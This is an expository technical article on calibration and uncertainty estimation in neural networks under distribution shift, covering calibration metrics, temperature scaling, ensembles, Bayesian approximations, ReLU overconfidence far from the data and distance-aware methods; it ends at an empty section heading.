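# How neural network uncertainty estimates degrade under distribution shift

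## What calibrated confidence is, and what changes when data shift

A neural network that classifies inputs, such as medical scans as healthy or diseased, returns a probability for every class on a fixed list. Users treat the largest probability as a measure of how far to trust the answer. A hospital can accept the network's reading of a scan when that probability is high and send the case to a doctor when it is low. A self-driving car can rely more on its other sensors when its camera network gives similar probabilities to a clear road and a blocked one. These rules depend on calibration, the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. If a network is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with a probability of 80% are right.

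Calibration is fairly easy to achieve on data that resemble the training data. It becomes harder when the data change, as when a network is used in another hospital, in another season or for another research question. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the network meets in use. Under shift, a network usually makes more mistakes, and nobody can wholly prevent that. Its probabilities often don't fall as its accuracy does, which is more troublesome because a rule meant to catch the mistakes then no longer catches them.

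### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number for each of its $K$ classes. These numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, can be negative or larger than one, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and fox become probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The network's answer is dog, the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability, 0.936. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so logits of 104, 101 and 100 would give the same result.

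Nothing in the formula makes 0.936 match a frequency in the world. For that one needs a further condition, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write as follows, with $\hat{Y}$ for the network's answer, $Y$ for the correct one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

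This condition concerns only the top answer. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) also describes a stricter condition, which requires the whole list of probabilities to be right. Among all inputs with the output 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, for example, cats must make up 4.7% and foxes 1.7%. A network can meet the first condition but not the second if it gives the lower-ranked answers the wrong probabilities. Most experiments use the first because it is much easier to estimate.

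### Measures of calibration, and what each leaves out

Confidence varies continuously, so a finite test set holds almost no two predictions with the same value, and nobody can check the condition at each $p$ separately. The usual way round this is to sort the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, say from 0.8 to 0.9 and from 0.9 to 1. Within each bin $B_m$ one compares the share of right answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, with the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin out of $n$ in all:

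$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The best possible expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The measured value depends on how predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions. Minderer and colleagues also warned that estimates of ECE can be strongly biased. Overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out.

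Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a predictor returning the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated but carries no information about any particular input. If it rains on 30% of days in a city, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Similarly, a classifier with ten equally common classes can reach an ECE of zero by giving each class a 10% probability every time, because it is right one time in ten.

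The Brier score, which dates from weather forecasting in 1950, does not have this loophole. It is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which counts as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, averaged over the test set:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_{ik} - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\bigr)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and a perfect predictor scores 0. The constant ten-class predictor above scores 0.90. (Some papers, including that of Ovadia and colleagues, also divide the score by the number of classes.) The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities.

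The score also splits into three parts. Group the predictions by their forecast, and write $f_g$ for the list of probabilities that group $g$ shares, $o_g$ for the class frequencies that occurred in the group, $\bar{o}$ for the frequencies in the whole test set and $n_g$ for the size of the group. Then

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\lVert f_g - o_g\rVert^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\lVert o_g - \bar{o}\rVert^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k \bar{o}_k(1-\bar{o}_k)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

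Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so smaller values are better. Resolution is large when the forecasts separate groups of cases that turn out differently. Uncertainty depends only on the test set. The constant predictor has zero reliability and zero resolution, so its score equals the uncertainty term, 0.90. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score can be split into these three terms.

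The split is useful because calibration error alone can make a harmful change look like an improvement. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examines a recalibration method that ranked best in an earlier comparison based only on calibration error. The method replaces each class probability with the frequency observed in its bin. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, it cut the average miscalibration of seven networks from 0.039 to 0.003, on a scale where uncertainty is 0.99. But accuracy dropped from 77.5% to 48.3%, and the Brier score more than doubled.

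Ovadia and colleagues note that errors in the probabilities of rare events barely affect the Brier score. The score also combines accuracy and calibration in one number, so a rise under shift is not enough alone to tell which of the two got worse.

The third common measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class:

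$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Negative log-likelihood is also a proper scoring rule, and most classifiers are trained by minimising it. Its weakness is its sensitivity to very low probabilities for the correct class. An example adds 0.105 to the sum if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, but 13.8, about 131 times as much, if that probability is one in a million. A few such errors can therefore decide a comparison between two methods.

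### A network that stays at 90%

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions, each with 90% confidence. On familiar data, 90 are right. On shifted data, the confidence stays at 90%, but only 60 are right. For simplicity, we treat the confidence as a forecast of the probability that the answer is right. A right answer adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ to the Brier sum, and a wrong one adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Resolution is zero in both cases because all the forecasts are the same.

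| | Familiar data, 90% confidence | Shifted data, 90% confidence | Shifted data, 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Reliability part | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Uncertainty part | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| NLL | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The last column shows what we could hope for from a network with good uncertainty estimates. It is no more accurate on the shifted data, but its confidence has fallen to 60% and its ECE is zero again. So of the total rise of 0.24 in the Brier score, 0.15 comes from the task becoming harder, and the other 0.09, which better uncertainty estimates can remove, comes from confidence that stayed too high.

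### Ways in which data can change

The joint distribution of inputs and correct answers is $p(x, y)$ in training and $q(x, y)$ in use. Either distribution factors as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, with $q$ in place of $p$ for the second, and each standard kind of shift changes one factor while the other stays fixed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the definitions side by side.

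In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, $q(x) \neq p(x)$, but the relation between input and answer stays the same, $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$. This happens, for example, when a network trained on sharp photographs is given blurred ones, because blurring a photograph of a dog doesn't change its correct label.

In label shift, the class frequencies change, $q(y) \neq p(y)$, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$. For example, influenza causes the same symptoms in July as in January, but far fewer patients with a cough have it in July. A diagnostic network trained on winter patients will therefore overestimate the probability of influenza in summer. A known correction for changed class frequencies works under certain conditions.

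The relation between input and answer can change, so that $q(y \mid x) \neq p(y \mid x)$. This is often called concept shift. If doctors lower the blood pressure at which they diagnose hypertension, readings between the new and old thresholds have a different correct label, and a network trained on the old threshold will be confidently wrong about them.

Finally, an input may belong to none of the network's classes, such as a letter shown to a network trained to read digits, so every possible answer is wrong. Such inputs are the clearest case of out-of-distribution (OOD) data, although many authors use the term for any data from a distribution other than the training distribution.

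Real shifts seldom involve only one kind of change. A new hospital may have both a different scanner and sicker patients. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) describes covariate shift and label shift as the most popular assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with, and reports the criticism that neither alone is sufficient for common tasks. Covariate shift by definition leaves $p(y \mid x)$ unchanged, but one cannot check this without correct answers for the new data.

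### Why calibration does not carry over

The probability in the definition of calibration is taken over a particular population of inputs and answers. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) make this explicit in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, where they call a forecaster calibrated "with respect to a distribution". A network with fixed weights can therefore be calibrated for one population and badly miscalibrated for another.

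Covariate shift gives the simplest example of how a calibrated network can become overconfident. Among the pictures to which a network assigns 90% confidence, suppose 80% are sharp and 20% are blurred. If the network is right on 98% of the sharp pictures and 58% of the blurred ones, its accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.98 + 0.2 \times 0.58 = 0.90$, so it is calibrated at this confidence level. If the data then shift so that 95% of the pictures at this confidence level are blurred, accuracy falls to $0.05 \times 0.98 + 0.95 \times 0.58 = 0.60$. The network still treats each picture the same way and is just as likely to be right on it, but more of the pictures given 90% confidence are now blurred.

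Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, turned this observation into an exact condition. For any confidence level $s$,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \hat{P} = s) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(x \mid \hat{P} = s)}\bigl[P(\text{right} \mid x)\bigr]$$

Covariate shift changes only the inputs over which the average runs, not the term inside the brackets. A calibrated network therefore stays calibrated if and only if that average stays the same at every confidence level. This can happen by luck or by symmetry even when the inputs change a great deal, but in their experiments calibration got much worse. They calibrated networks on the training domain and then measured ECE on another one. For digits, ECE rose from 1.54% to 16.2% when the data changed from postal scans and house numbers to a different handwritten set. For a network trained on art, cartoons and sketches, it rose from 3.84%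 to 22.3% on photographs. The largest jump, from 1.47% to 55.8%, occurred when a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was tested on sketches of the same classes.

When data shift, networks usually become overconfident, but they can also become underconfident. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (Pampari and Ermon, 2020) gives a constructed example in which inputs with a predicted probability between 70% and 80% were positive about that often in the original data but almost always in the new data. Recalibrating a network on the original data can even make its calibration on the new data worse.

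In general, we cannot detect miscalibration on new data from the inputs alone, without the correct answers. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this in a few lines. Suppose all the new inputs look alike, and either a quarter or three quarters of them could be positive. The labelled old data and the unlabelled new inputs are identical in both cases, so any procedure must return the same probability $q$. Its error is $|q - 1/4|$ in the first case and $|q - 3/4|$ in the second, and no choice of $q$ makes both smaller than 1/4.

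Even knowing the overall accuracy on the new data may not help detect a loss of calibration. In a second construction by Afrin and Shihab, half the cases have a score of 1/4, the other half have a score of 3/4, and the scores are perfectly calibrated. After the shift, cases with a score of 1/4 are positive 3/4 of the time, and cases with a score of 3/4 are positive only 1/4 of the time. The share of positives is still 1/2 and the distribution of scores is unchanged, but the calibration error has risen from 0 to 1/2.

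These are worst cases, and the proofs allow the relation between input and answer to change without limit. Under pure covariate shift, we can in theory correct the calibration by weighting each labelled old example by $q(x)/p(x)$, the ratio of how common such an input is in the new data to how common it was in the old, and recalibrating on the weighted set. This works only if the old data contain examples like those in the new data. Afrin and Shihab tried it on language models that grade answers to questions. On a shift they built to satisfy the assumptions, weighting lowered the average Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256. On transfers between real tasks, such as from mathematics problems to summaries, the score was 0.362 with or without weighting, because the questions in the different tasks had so little in common that there were no useful old examples to weight.

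### Temperature scaling

The simplest estimate of uncertainty is the softmax confidence of a single network. Training minimises a proper scoring rule, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities. With limited data, a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. Guo and colleagues found that large networks did this, which made their probabilities on new examples worse. On CIFAR-100, a network with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.53%, while an older five-layer design, which was much less accurate, had 4.85%.

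Their remedy was temperature scaling. One divides all the logits by a single positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, the logits 4, 1 and 0 give the dog a probability of 0.736 instead of 0.936. The order of the classes is the same for any $T$, so the network's answers and accuracy do not change. Practitioners choose $T$ after training by minimising the NLL on labelled examples that the network has not trained on. This correction lowered the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of a 161-layer network on ImageNet from 6.28% to 1.99%. A more flexible correction, with a full matrix of adjustable numbers, overfitted and raised the ECE of the 110-layer network to 25.49%.

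This was in 2017, and Minderer and colleagues report that some later image networks were well calibrated without any correction. Temperature scaling is still widely used. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) calls it the most popular method for calibrating classifiers and traces the idea to a statistical test that Cox published in 1958.

Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. The temperature $T$ corrects average overconfidence on the validation data, and the same value then applies to every input. For the network that stays at 90% confidence, a temperature fitted to the familiar data would be exactly 1, because its confidence there already matches its accuracy. The gap of 0.30 on the shifted data would therefore remain.

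### Averaging over many networks

The other methods start from the fact that many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well. Because they all fit the same data, these settings give similar predictions on inputs like it, but their predictions may differ elsewhere. A single network uses only one of these settings, so its confidence doesn't reflect the disagreement among them. This kind of uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more data could reduce, is called epistemic uncertainty.

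Bayesian statistics has a formula for taking it into account. Start with a prior distribution over the weights $w$, update it on the training data $D$ to get the posterior $p(w \mid D)$, and average the predictions of all possible networks in proportion to their posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

For a network with millions of weights nobody can compute this integral exactly. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w \mid \theta)$ and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ until it is as close to the posterior as its form allows. In the version by Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, each weight has a normal distribution with its own mean and spread, which doubles the number of quantities to learn. Training minimises

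$$\mathcal{F}(\theta) = \text{KL}\bigl[q(w \mid \theta)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{q(w \mid \theta)}\bigl[\log p(D \mid w)\bigr]$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. The first term keeps the weights near the prior and the second makes them fit the data. To make a prediction one draws several sets of weights from $q$ and averages the outputs. The hope was that weights the data do not pin down would keep a wide spread, and that predictions which depend on them would come out uncertain.

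Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from networks that people were training anyway. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, to prevent overfitting. Normally one turns it off when training is over. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on, running the same input through the network $R$ times with different units missing, and averaging:

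$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} p(y \mid x, w_r)$$

Here $w_r$ stands for the weights that remain in run $r$. They showed that training with dropout amounts to a form of variational inference for a statistical model called the deep Gaussian process, so the spread of predictions across runs can be interpreted as Bayesian uncertainty. They also trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii and used them to predict values far past the end of the record. The ordinary network returned a senseless value with no indication of uncertainty. With dropout left on during prediction, the result was still senseless, but predictions varied widely between runs.

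A deep ensemble is cruder than either, and needs no Bayesian theory. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained $M$ networks separately, each from its own random starting weights and with the data in its own random order, and averaged their probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m)$$

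"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles" recommends ensembles of five networks, each trained on the whole training set. Training each network on a random resample instead, as is common with other ensembles, made the results worse, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

Suppose an ensemble has three members that choose between two classes, A and B. On some unfamiliar input, the members give class A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10. The first two are confident in A and the third is confident in B, with an average confidence of 0.92. The ensemble's probability for A is $(0.95 + 0.90 + 0.10)/3 = 0.65$, so it is less confident than its members, only because they disagree. Averaging can never make an ensemble more confident than its members are on average. Because squared error is convex, the ensemble's Brier score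 is also always at least as good as the average of its members' scores, whether or not the data have shifted.

This benefit depends on the members disagreeing, however. Had the third member given 0.94, the ensemble would have been at 0.93, and if the right answer was B, it would have been nearly as wrong as any one network. Members with the same design that learn from the same data can make the same mistakes, and the convexity argument does not rule out such shared errors. The Bayesian methods have a similar problem. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues remark that even exact Bayesian averaging is not guaranteed to work under shift, since the posterior can only weight the networks that the prior allows. How often members disagree on shifted inputs has to be measured by experiment, and the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues was the first large attempt to do so.

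### Calibration and the detection of strange inputs

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested separately whether probabilities match frequencies and whether uncertainty rises on inputs that belong to no known class. Calibration cannot be measured on those inputs because they have no correct labels. Softmax probabilities must also sum to one for any input, so with two classes the confidence cannot fall below 50%, even on a picture of something that is neither. Researchers therefore look at how confidence ranks the inputs, checking whether it is lower on the unfamiliar ones than on the familiar ones.

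Neither good calibration nor good ranking guarantees the other. Suppose half the inputs in a stream are familiar, with 90% accuracy, and half are shifted, with 60%. A network that assigns a confidence of 0.75 to every input is perfectly calibrated on this stream, but its confidence is useless for telling the halves apart. Another network, which assigns 0.99 to each familiar input and 0.98 to each shifted one, separates the halves perfectly, although both values are far too high. With labelled examples from both halves, one could recalibrate the second network by mapping 0.99 to 0.90 and 0.98 to 0.60. Remapping cannot help the first network separate the halves, because any function of its confidence gives every input the same value.

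## Why a network can be most confident far from its training data

In networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common type, confidence eventually rises towards 100% as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. Confidence therefore doesn't even rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones that are far enough away. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this rise in confidence in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and returns the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

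### The theorem

A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions. Within region $r$, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $f(x) = V_r x + a_r$, and each row of the matrix $V_r$ belongs to one class. Suppose that no $V_r$ has two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ such that

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

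Here $\alpha x$ is the input with all its numbers multiplied by $\alpha$. The proof takes four steps.

1. Each unit is either on, when it passes its sum along, or off, when it returns zero. As long as the same units stay on, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so the logits are linear in the input. A network with $N$ units has at most $2^N$ patterns of on and off, hence finitely many regions.
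2. The regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between two points of a region stays inside it. A ray from the origin through $x$ therefore cannot leave a region and return to it later. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must at some point enter one that it never leaves.
3. In this last region the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the class's row of the matrix. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of all the others, and its lead grows in proportion to $\alpha$.
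4. As the differences between the logits grow without limit, the softmax probability of the leading class tends to 1.

The theorem's conditions are mostly weak. It covers networks with convolutional layers, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling. It assumes that no two rows are identical, since identical rows would make two logits change in exactly the same way throughout a region. Hein and colleagues call this hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. "Almost every" excludes only the directions in which two classes tie exactly. The one demanding condition is that inputs can grow without limit. The theorem doesn't depend on the training data, so collecting more cannot prevent the overconfidence.

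Suppose a network takes a single number $x$ as input and has two classes, with logits $2x$ and 0, and all its training examples lie between −1 and 1. For positive $x$, its confidence is $\sigma(2x) = 1/(1+e^{-2x})$. This is 0.88 at $x = 1$, the edge of the training data, and above 0.9999 at $x = 5$, where there are no training examples.

Dividing the logit by a fixed temperature $T$ only moves the overconfidence farther from the training data. The confidence becomes $\sigma(2x/T)$, so the network reaches any given level $T$ times as far out. With $T = 2$, it exceeds 0.9999 at $x = 10$ instead of $x = 5$. A temperature of 25 would lower the confidence at $x = 5$ to 0.60. But at $x = 1$, on inputs like those in the training data, the confidence would be 0.52, barely above chance.

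Ensembles can also be overconfident far from their training data. There, each member gives nearly all its probability to one class, so the ensemble's confidence approaches the share of members that predict the most common class. If they all predict the same class, it approaches 1. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) make this point in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, and observe that ensembles mostly add uncertainty near the boundary between classes.

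A ReLU network becomes overconfident far from its training data because its logits keep growing as the input moves away along a straight line, not because of the softmax itself. Hein and colleagues also considered an older design, the radial basis function network, whose units respond to an input according to its distance from a training example. Far from all the examples, every response fades to zero, so the logits become equal and the softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability close to $1/K$.

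### A bound from uncertain weights

Suppose the weight in the example is uncertain. The data between −1 and 1 might fit a weight of 1 or 3 almost as well as 2, and the further out we go, the more these alternatives differ. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that accounting for this uncertainty, even in the last layer alone, keeps the confidence of a two-class network below 1 at any distance.

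They used the Laplace approximation, which Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Laplace Redux*. The method takes a network trained as usual and, without retraining it, measures how sharply the training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. It then approximates the posterior over the weights with a normal distribution that is centred on the trained values and wider in directions where the loss rises more slowly.

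Let $\phi$ be the output of the second-to-last layer, $\mu$ the mean of the last layer's weights and $\Sigma$ their covariance. Averaging over the weights gives approximately

$$p(y = 1 \mid x) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top \phi}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}}\right)$$

This is the probit approximation. The numerator is the ordinary logit, and $\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi$ is its variance. Far out, $\phi$ grows in proportion to the distance, so the logit and its standard deviation grow at the same rate and their ratio levels off. The confidence can't exceed

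$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

in the limit, where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction in which the weights are most certain. The approximation never moves a probability across one half, so the network's answers stay the same.

In the example, let the weight have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.

| | Fixed weight | Fixed weight, $T = 2$ | Uncertain weight |
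|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence at $x = 1$ | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.845 |
| Confidence at $x = 5$ | 0.99995 | 0.993 | 0.954 |
| Limit far away | 1 | 1 | 0.961 |

A limit of 0.961 helps little, because confidence still increases with distance. A hospital that accepts answers above 95% would send the case at $x = 1$ to a doctor and accept the one at $x = 5$. A wider spread lowers the limit, but it also lowers the confidence on familiar data. With a standard deviation of 3, the limit is 0.74 and the confidence at $x = 1$ falls to 0.72.

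Kristiadi and colleagues got better results in their experiments than the bound guarantees, partly because they tuned the spread to give low confidence on noise. They trained networks to separate two easily confused classes and tested them on random noise multiplied by 100. The ordinary networks had an average confidence between 98.8% and 100%, and the last-layer method reduced it to between 50.6% and 67.5%. However, the method also reduced average confidence on familiar test images, for instance from 96.3% to 76.4% for two classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

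The proof covers only two classes, and results with ten classes were mixed. On noise multiplied by 2,000, confidence fell from 98.7% to 17.4% for a CIFAR-10 network, close to the ideal 10%, but only from 100% to 99.9% for a network trained on handwritten digits. A version of the method that treats all the layers as uncertain, which needs more computation, lowered the digit network's confidence to 55.6%.

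*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), a follow-up by the same three researchers, acknowledges that the bound can be loose. It adds a source of variance that grows with the cube of the distance instead of the square, so the denominator outgrows the logit and confidence falls to $1/K$ for any number of classes. The extra variance is tiny near the data, and the basic version did little for inputs just outside them, so the researchers also applied the method to the network's internal representations. At a true positive rate of 95%, the false positive rate in detecting unfamiliar images fell from 24.8% to 3.6% for handwritten digits, but only from 29.8% to 24.2% for CIFAR-10.

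None of this guarantees good probabilities at moderate distances from the training data. Last-layer methods did poorly on shifted data in the 2019 benchmark, and even nearly exact Bayesian averaging can fail on corrupted images.

### Distance awareness and feature collapse

Liu and colleagues tried to build in the missing property, which they call distance awareness. A distance-aware model's uncertainty rises steadily with an input's distance from the training data. They justify this goal by imagining an opponent who chooses the correct answers outside the training domain. Against such an opponent, equal probabilities for all classes give the best guaranteed Brier score, so the model needs a way to distinguish inputs inside the domain from those outside it. They admit that this standard is cautious. A network that gave every class equal probability for a blurred photo of a dog would discard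 useful information it had learned.

Their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that makes predictions from an input's similarity to the training examples and has a larger variance where there are no similar examples. Its probabilities are

$$p(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\text{logits}(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\text{var}(x)}}\right)$$

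with $\lambda$ usually set to $\pi/8$. The denominator acts as a temperature that differs from input to input. Far from the training examples the variance approaches its maximum and the logits shrink towards zero, so the probabilities become equal.

But the new layer measures distance between internal representations, and very different inputs can have similar representations. Suppose a network learns to separate cats from dogs by the shape of their ears. Training doesn't require it to keep any other information, so it may represent a fox with pointed ears exactly as it represents a cat. The fox is then close to many training examples by the last layer's measure. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) named this effect feature collapse. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that it happens because ordinary training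 encourages a network to use whatever separates the known classes and allows it to discard the rest. According to *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), training a network together with a Gaussian process layer even encourages feature collapse.

To prevent collapse, the hidden layers $h$ should roughly preserve distances:

$$L_1\, d(x, x') \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le L_2\, d(x, x')$$

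The lower bound stops the network from mapping different inputs to the same point, and the upper bound stops small, meaningless changes to an input from moving its representation far. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction to their input. If each correction changes by at most $c < 1$ times the change in its block's input, a network of $m$ blocks satisfies the condition with $L_1 = (1-c)^m$ and $L_2 = (1+c)^m$. Spectral normalisation is meant to keep the corrections within this limit by scaling down any weight matrix that can stretch a vector too much.

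The guarantee is weak in a deep network. With $c = 0.5$ and ten blocks, $L_1$ is about 0.001, so the network could still bring two inputs a thousand times closer together. Liu and colleagues also note that a network can't strictly preserve distances if it compresses its input, and that strict preservation is probably undesirable because a classifier has to ignore some differences.

In a two-dimensional test with two crescents of points, SNGP was uncertain away from the crescents, as intended. An ensemble of ten networks was uncertain only near the boundary between the classes. A network with the Gaussian process layer but no spectral normalisation largely behaved the same way as the ensemble. The expected calibration errors on corrupted photographs were as follows.

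| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.153 | 0.258 | 0.103 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.150 | 0.268 | 0.074 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.100 | 0.059 | 0.049 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.099 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| Ensemble of ten ordinary networks | 0.092 | 0.146 | 0.047 |

The new last layer accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Feature collapse therefore explains little of the miscalibration on these images, or else spectral normalisation doesn't fix the collapse. Part of the gain may also be ordinary recalibration, since the layer has a scale that works much like a temperature, and the researchers fitted it on held-out data. Spectral normalisation mattered more on a language task, where a network had to sort chatbot requests into 150 services and recognise those that fitted none. The ordinary network's error was 0.024. Adding only the Gaussian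 process layer raised it to 0.075, but adding spectral normalisation as well lowered it to 0.014.

### Infinite distance and realistic shifts

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, because pixel brightness has a maximum and so can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues measured how much they had to scale up random noise before their networks were 99.9% confident. The median factor was only 1.5 for networks trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. When they forced the pixels back into the permitted range, at least 98.7% of the images in each case still got a confidence above 95%. So images with valid pixel values can trigger the failure, although these didn't look like anything a camera would record.

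They also trained networks to give low confidence on noise and on the most misleading images near it. This barely changed the test error. For CIFAR-10, it cut the share of overconfident answers on the rescaled valid images from 99.9% to 3.4%. Without the limit on brightness, multiplying the noise by about 45 was enough to make these networks 99.9% confident again, as the theorem predicts.

Adding layer normalisation to a network can remove the unlimited growth. It rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size for each input, so making the input larger soon has little effect. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that one such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however far the input is from the data. They also showed that other weights can fit the same data and still give unbounded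 outputs, so the result depends on how training proceeds. Even bounded outputs can be poorly calibrated, since a logit that never exceeds 10 still allows a confidence of 0.99995.

For realistic shifts, the strongest counter-evidence is in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023). They tested networks on data including rotated digits, noisy photographs, sketches and product reviews, and estimated how different each test set was by training a second model to distinguish it from the training data. The greater the difference, the closer the predictions came to the best constant prediction, which for a classifier is the class frequencies. Confidence therefore tended to fall with distance, the opposite of the theorem's result.

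Both results can be true because they concern different ways of moving an input away from the training data. Scaling up an input strengthens every signal it sends through the network. Rotating a digit or redrawing a photograph as a sketch changes the pattern instead, and Kang and colleagues found that the later layers, whose weights are tuned to familiar patterns, respond to it more weakly. The output then depends mostly on the constants that the network adds at each layer, which alone give roughly the class frequencies. This tendency has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors.

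*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) similarly found that plain softmax confidence ranked a familiar image above an unfamiliar one 75% to 99% of the time, depending on the data and the network, compared with 50% for guessing. Softmax confidence was unreliable in low dimensions, as with the two crescents.

A network's confidence can fall on unfamiliar inputs and still be much too high. In tests by Hein and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes.

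## The 2019 Google benchmark of seven methods on increasingly shifted data

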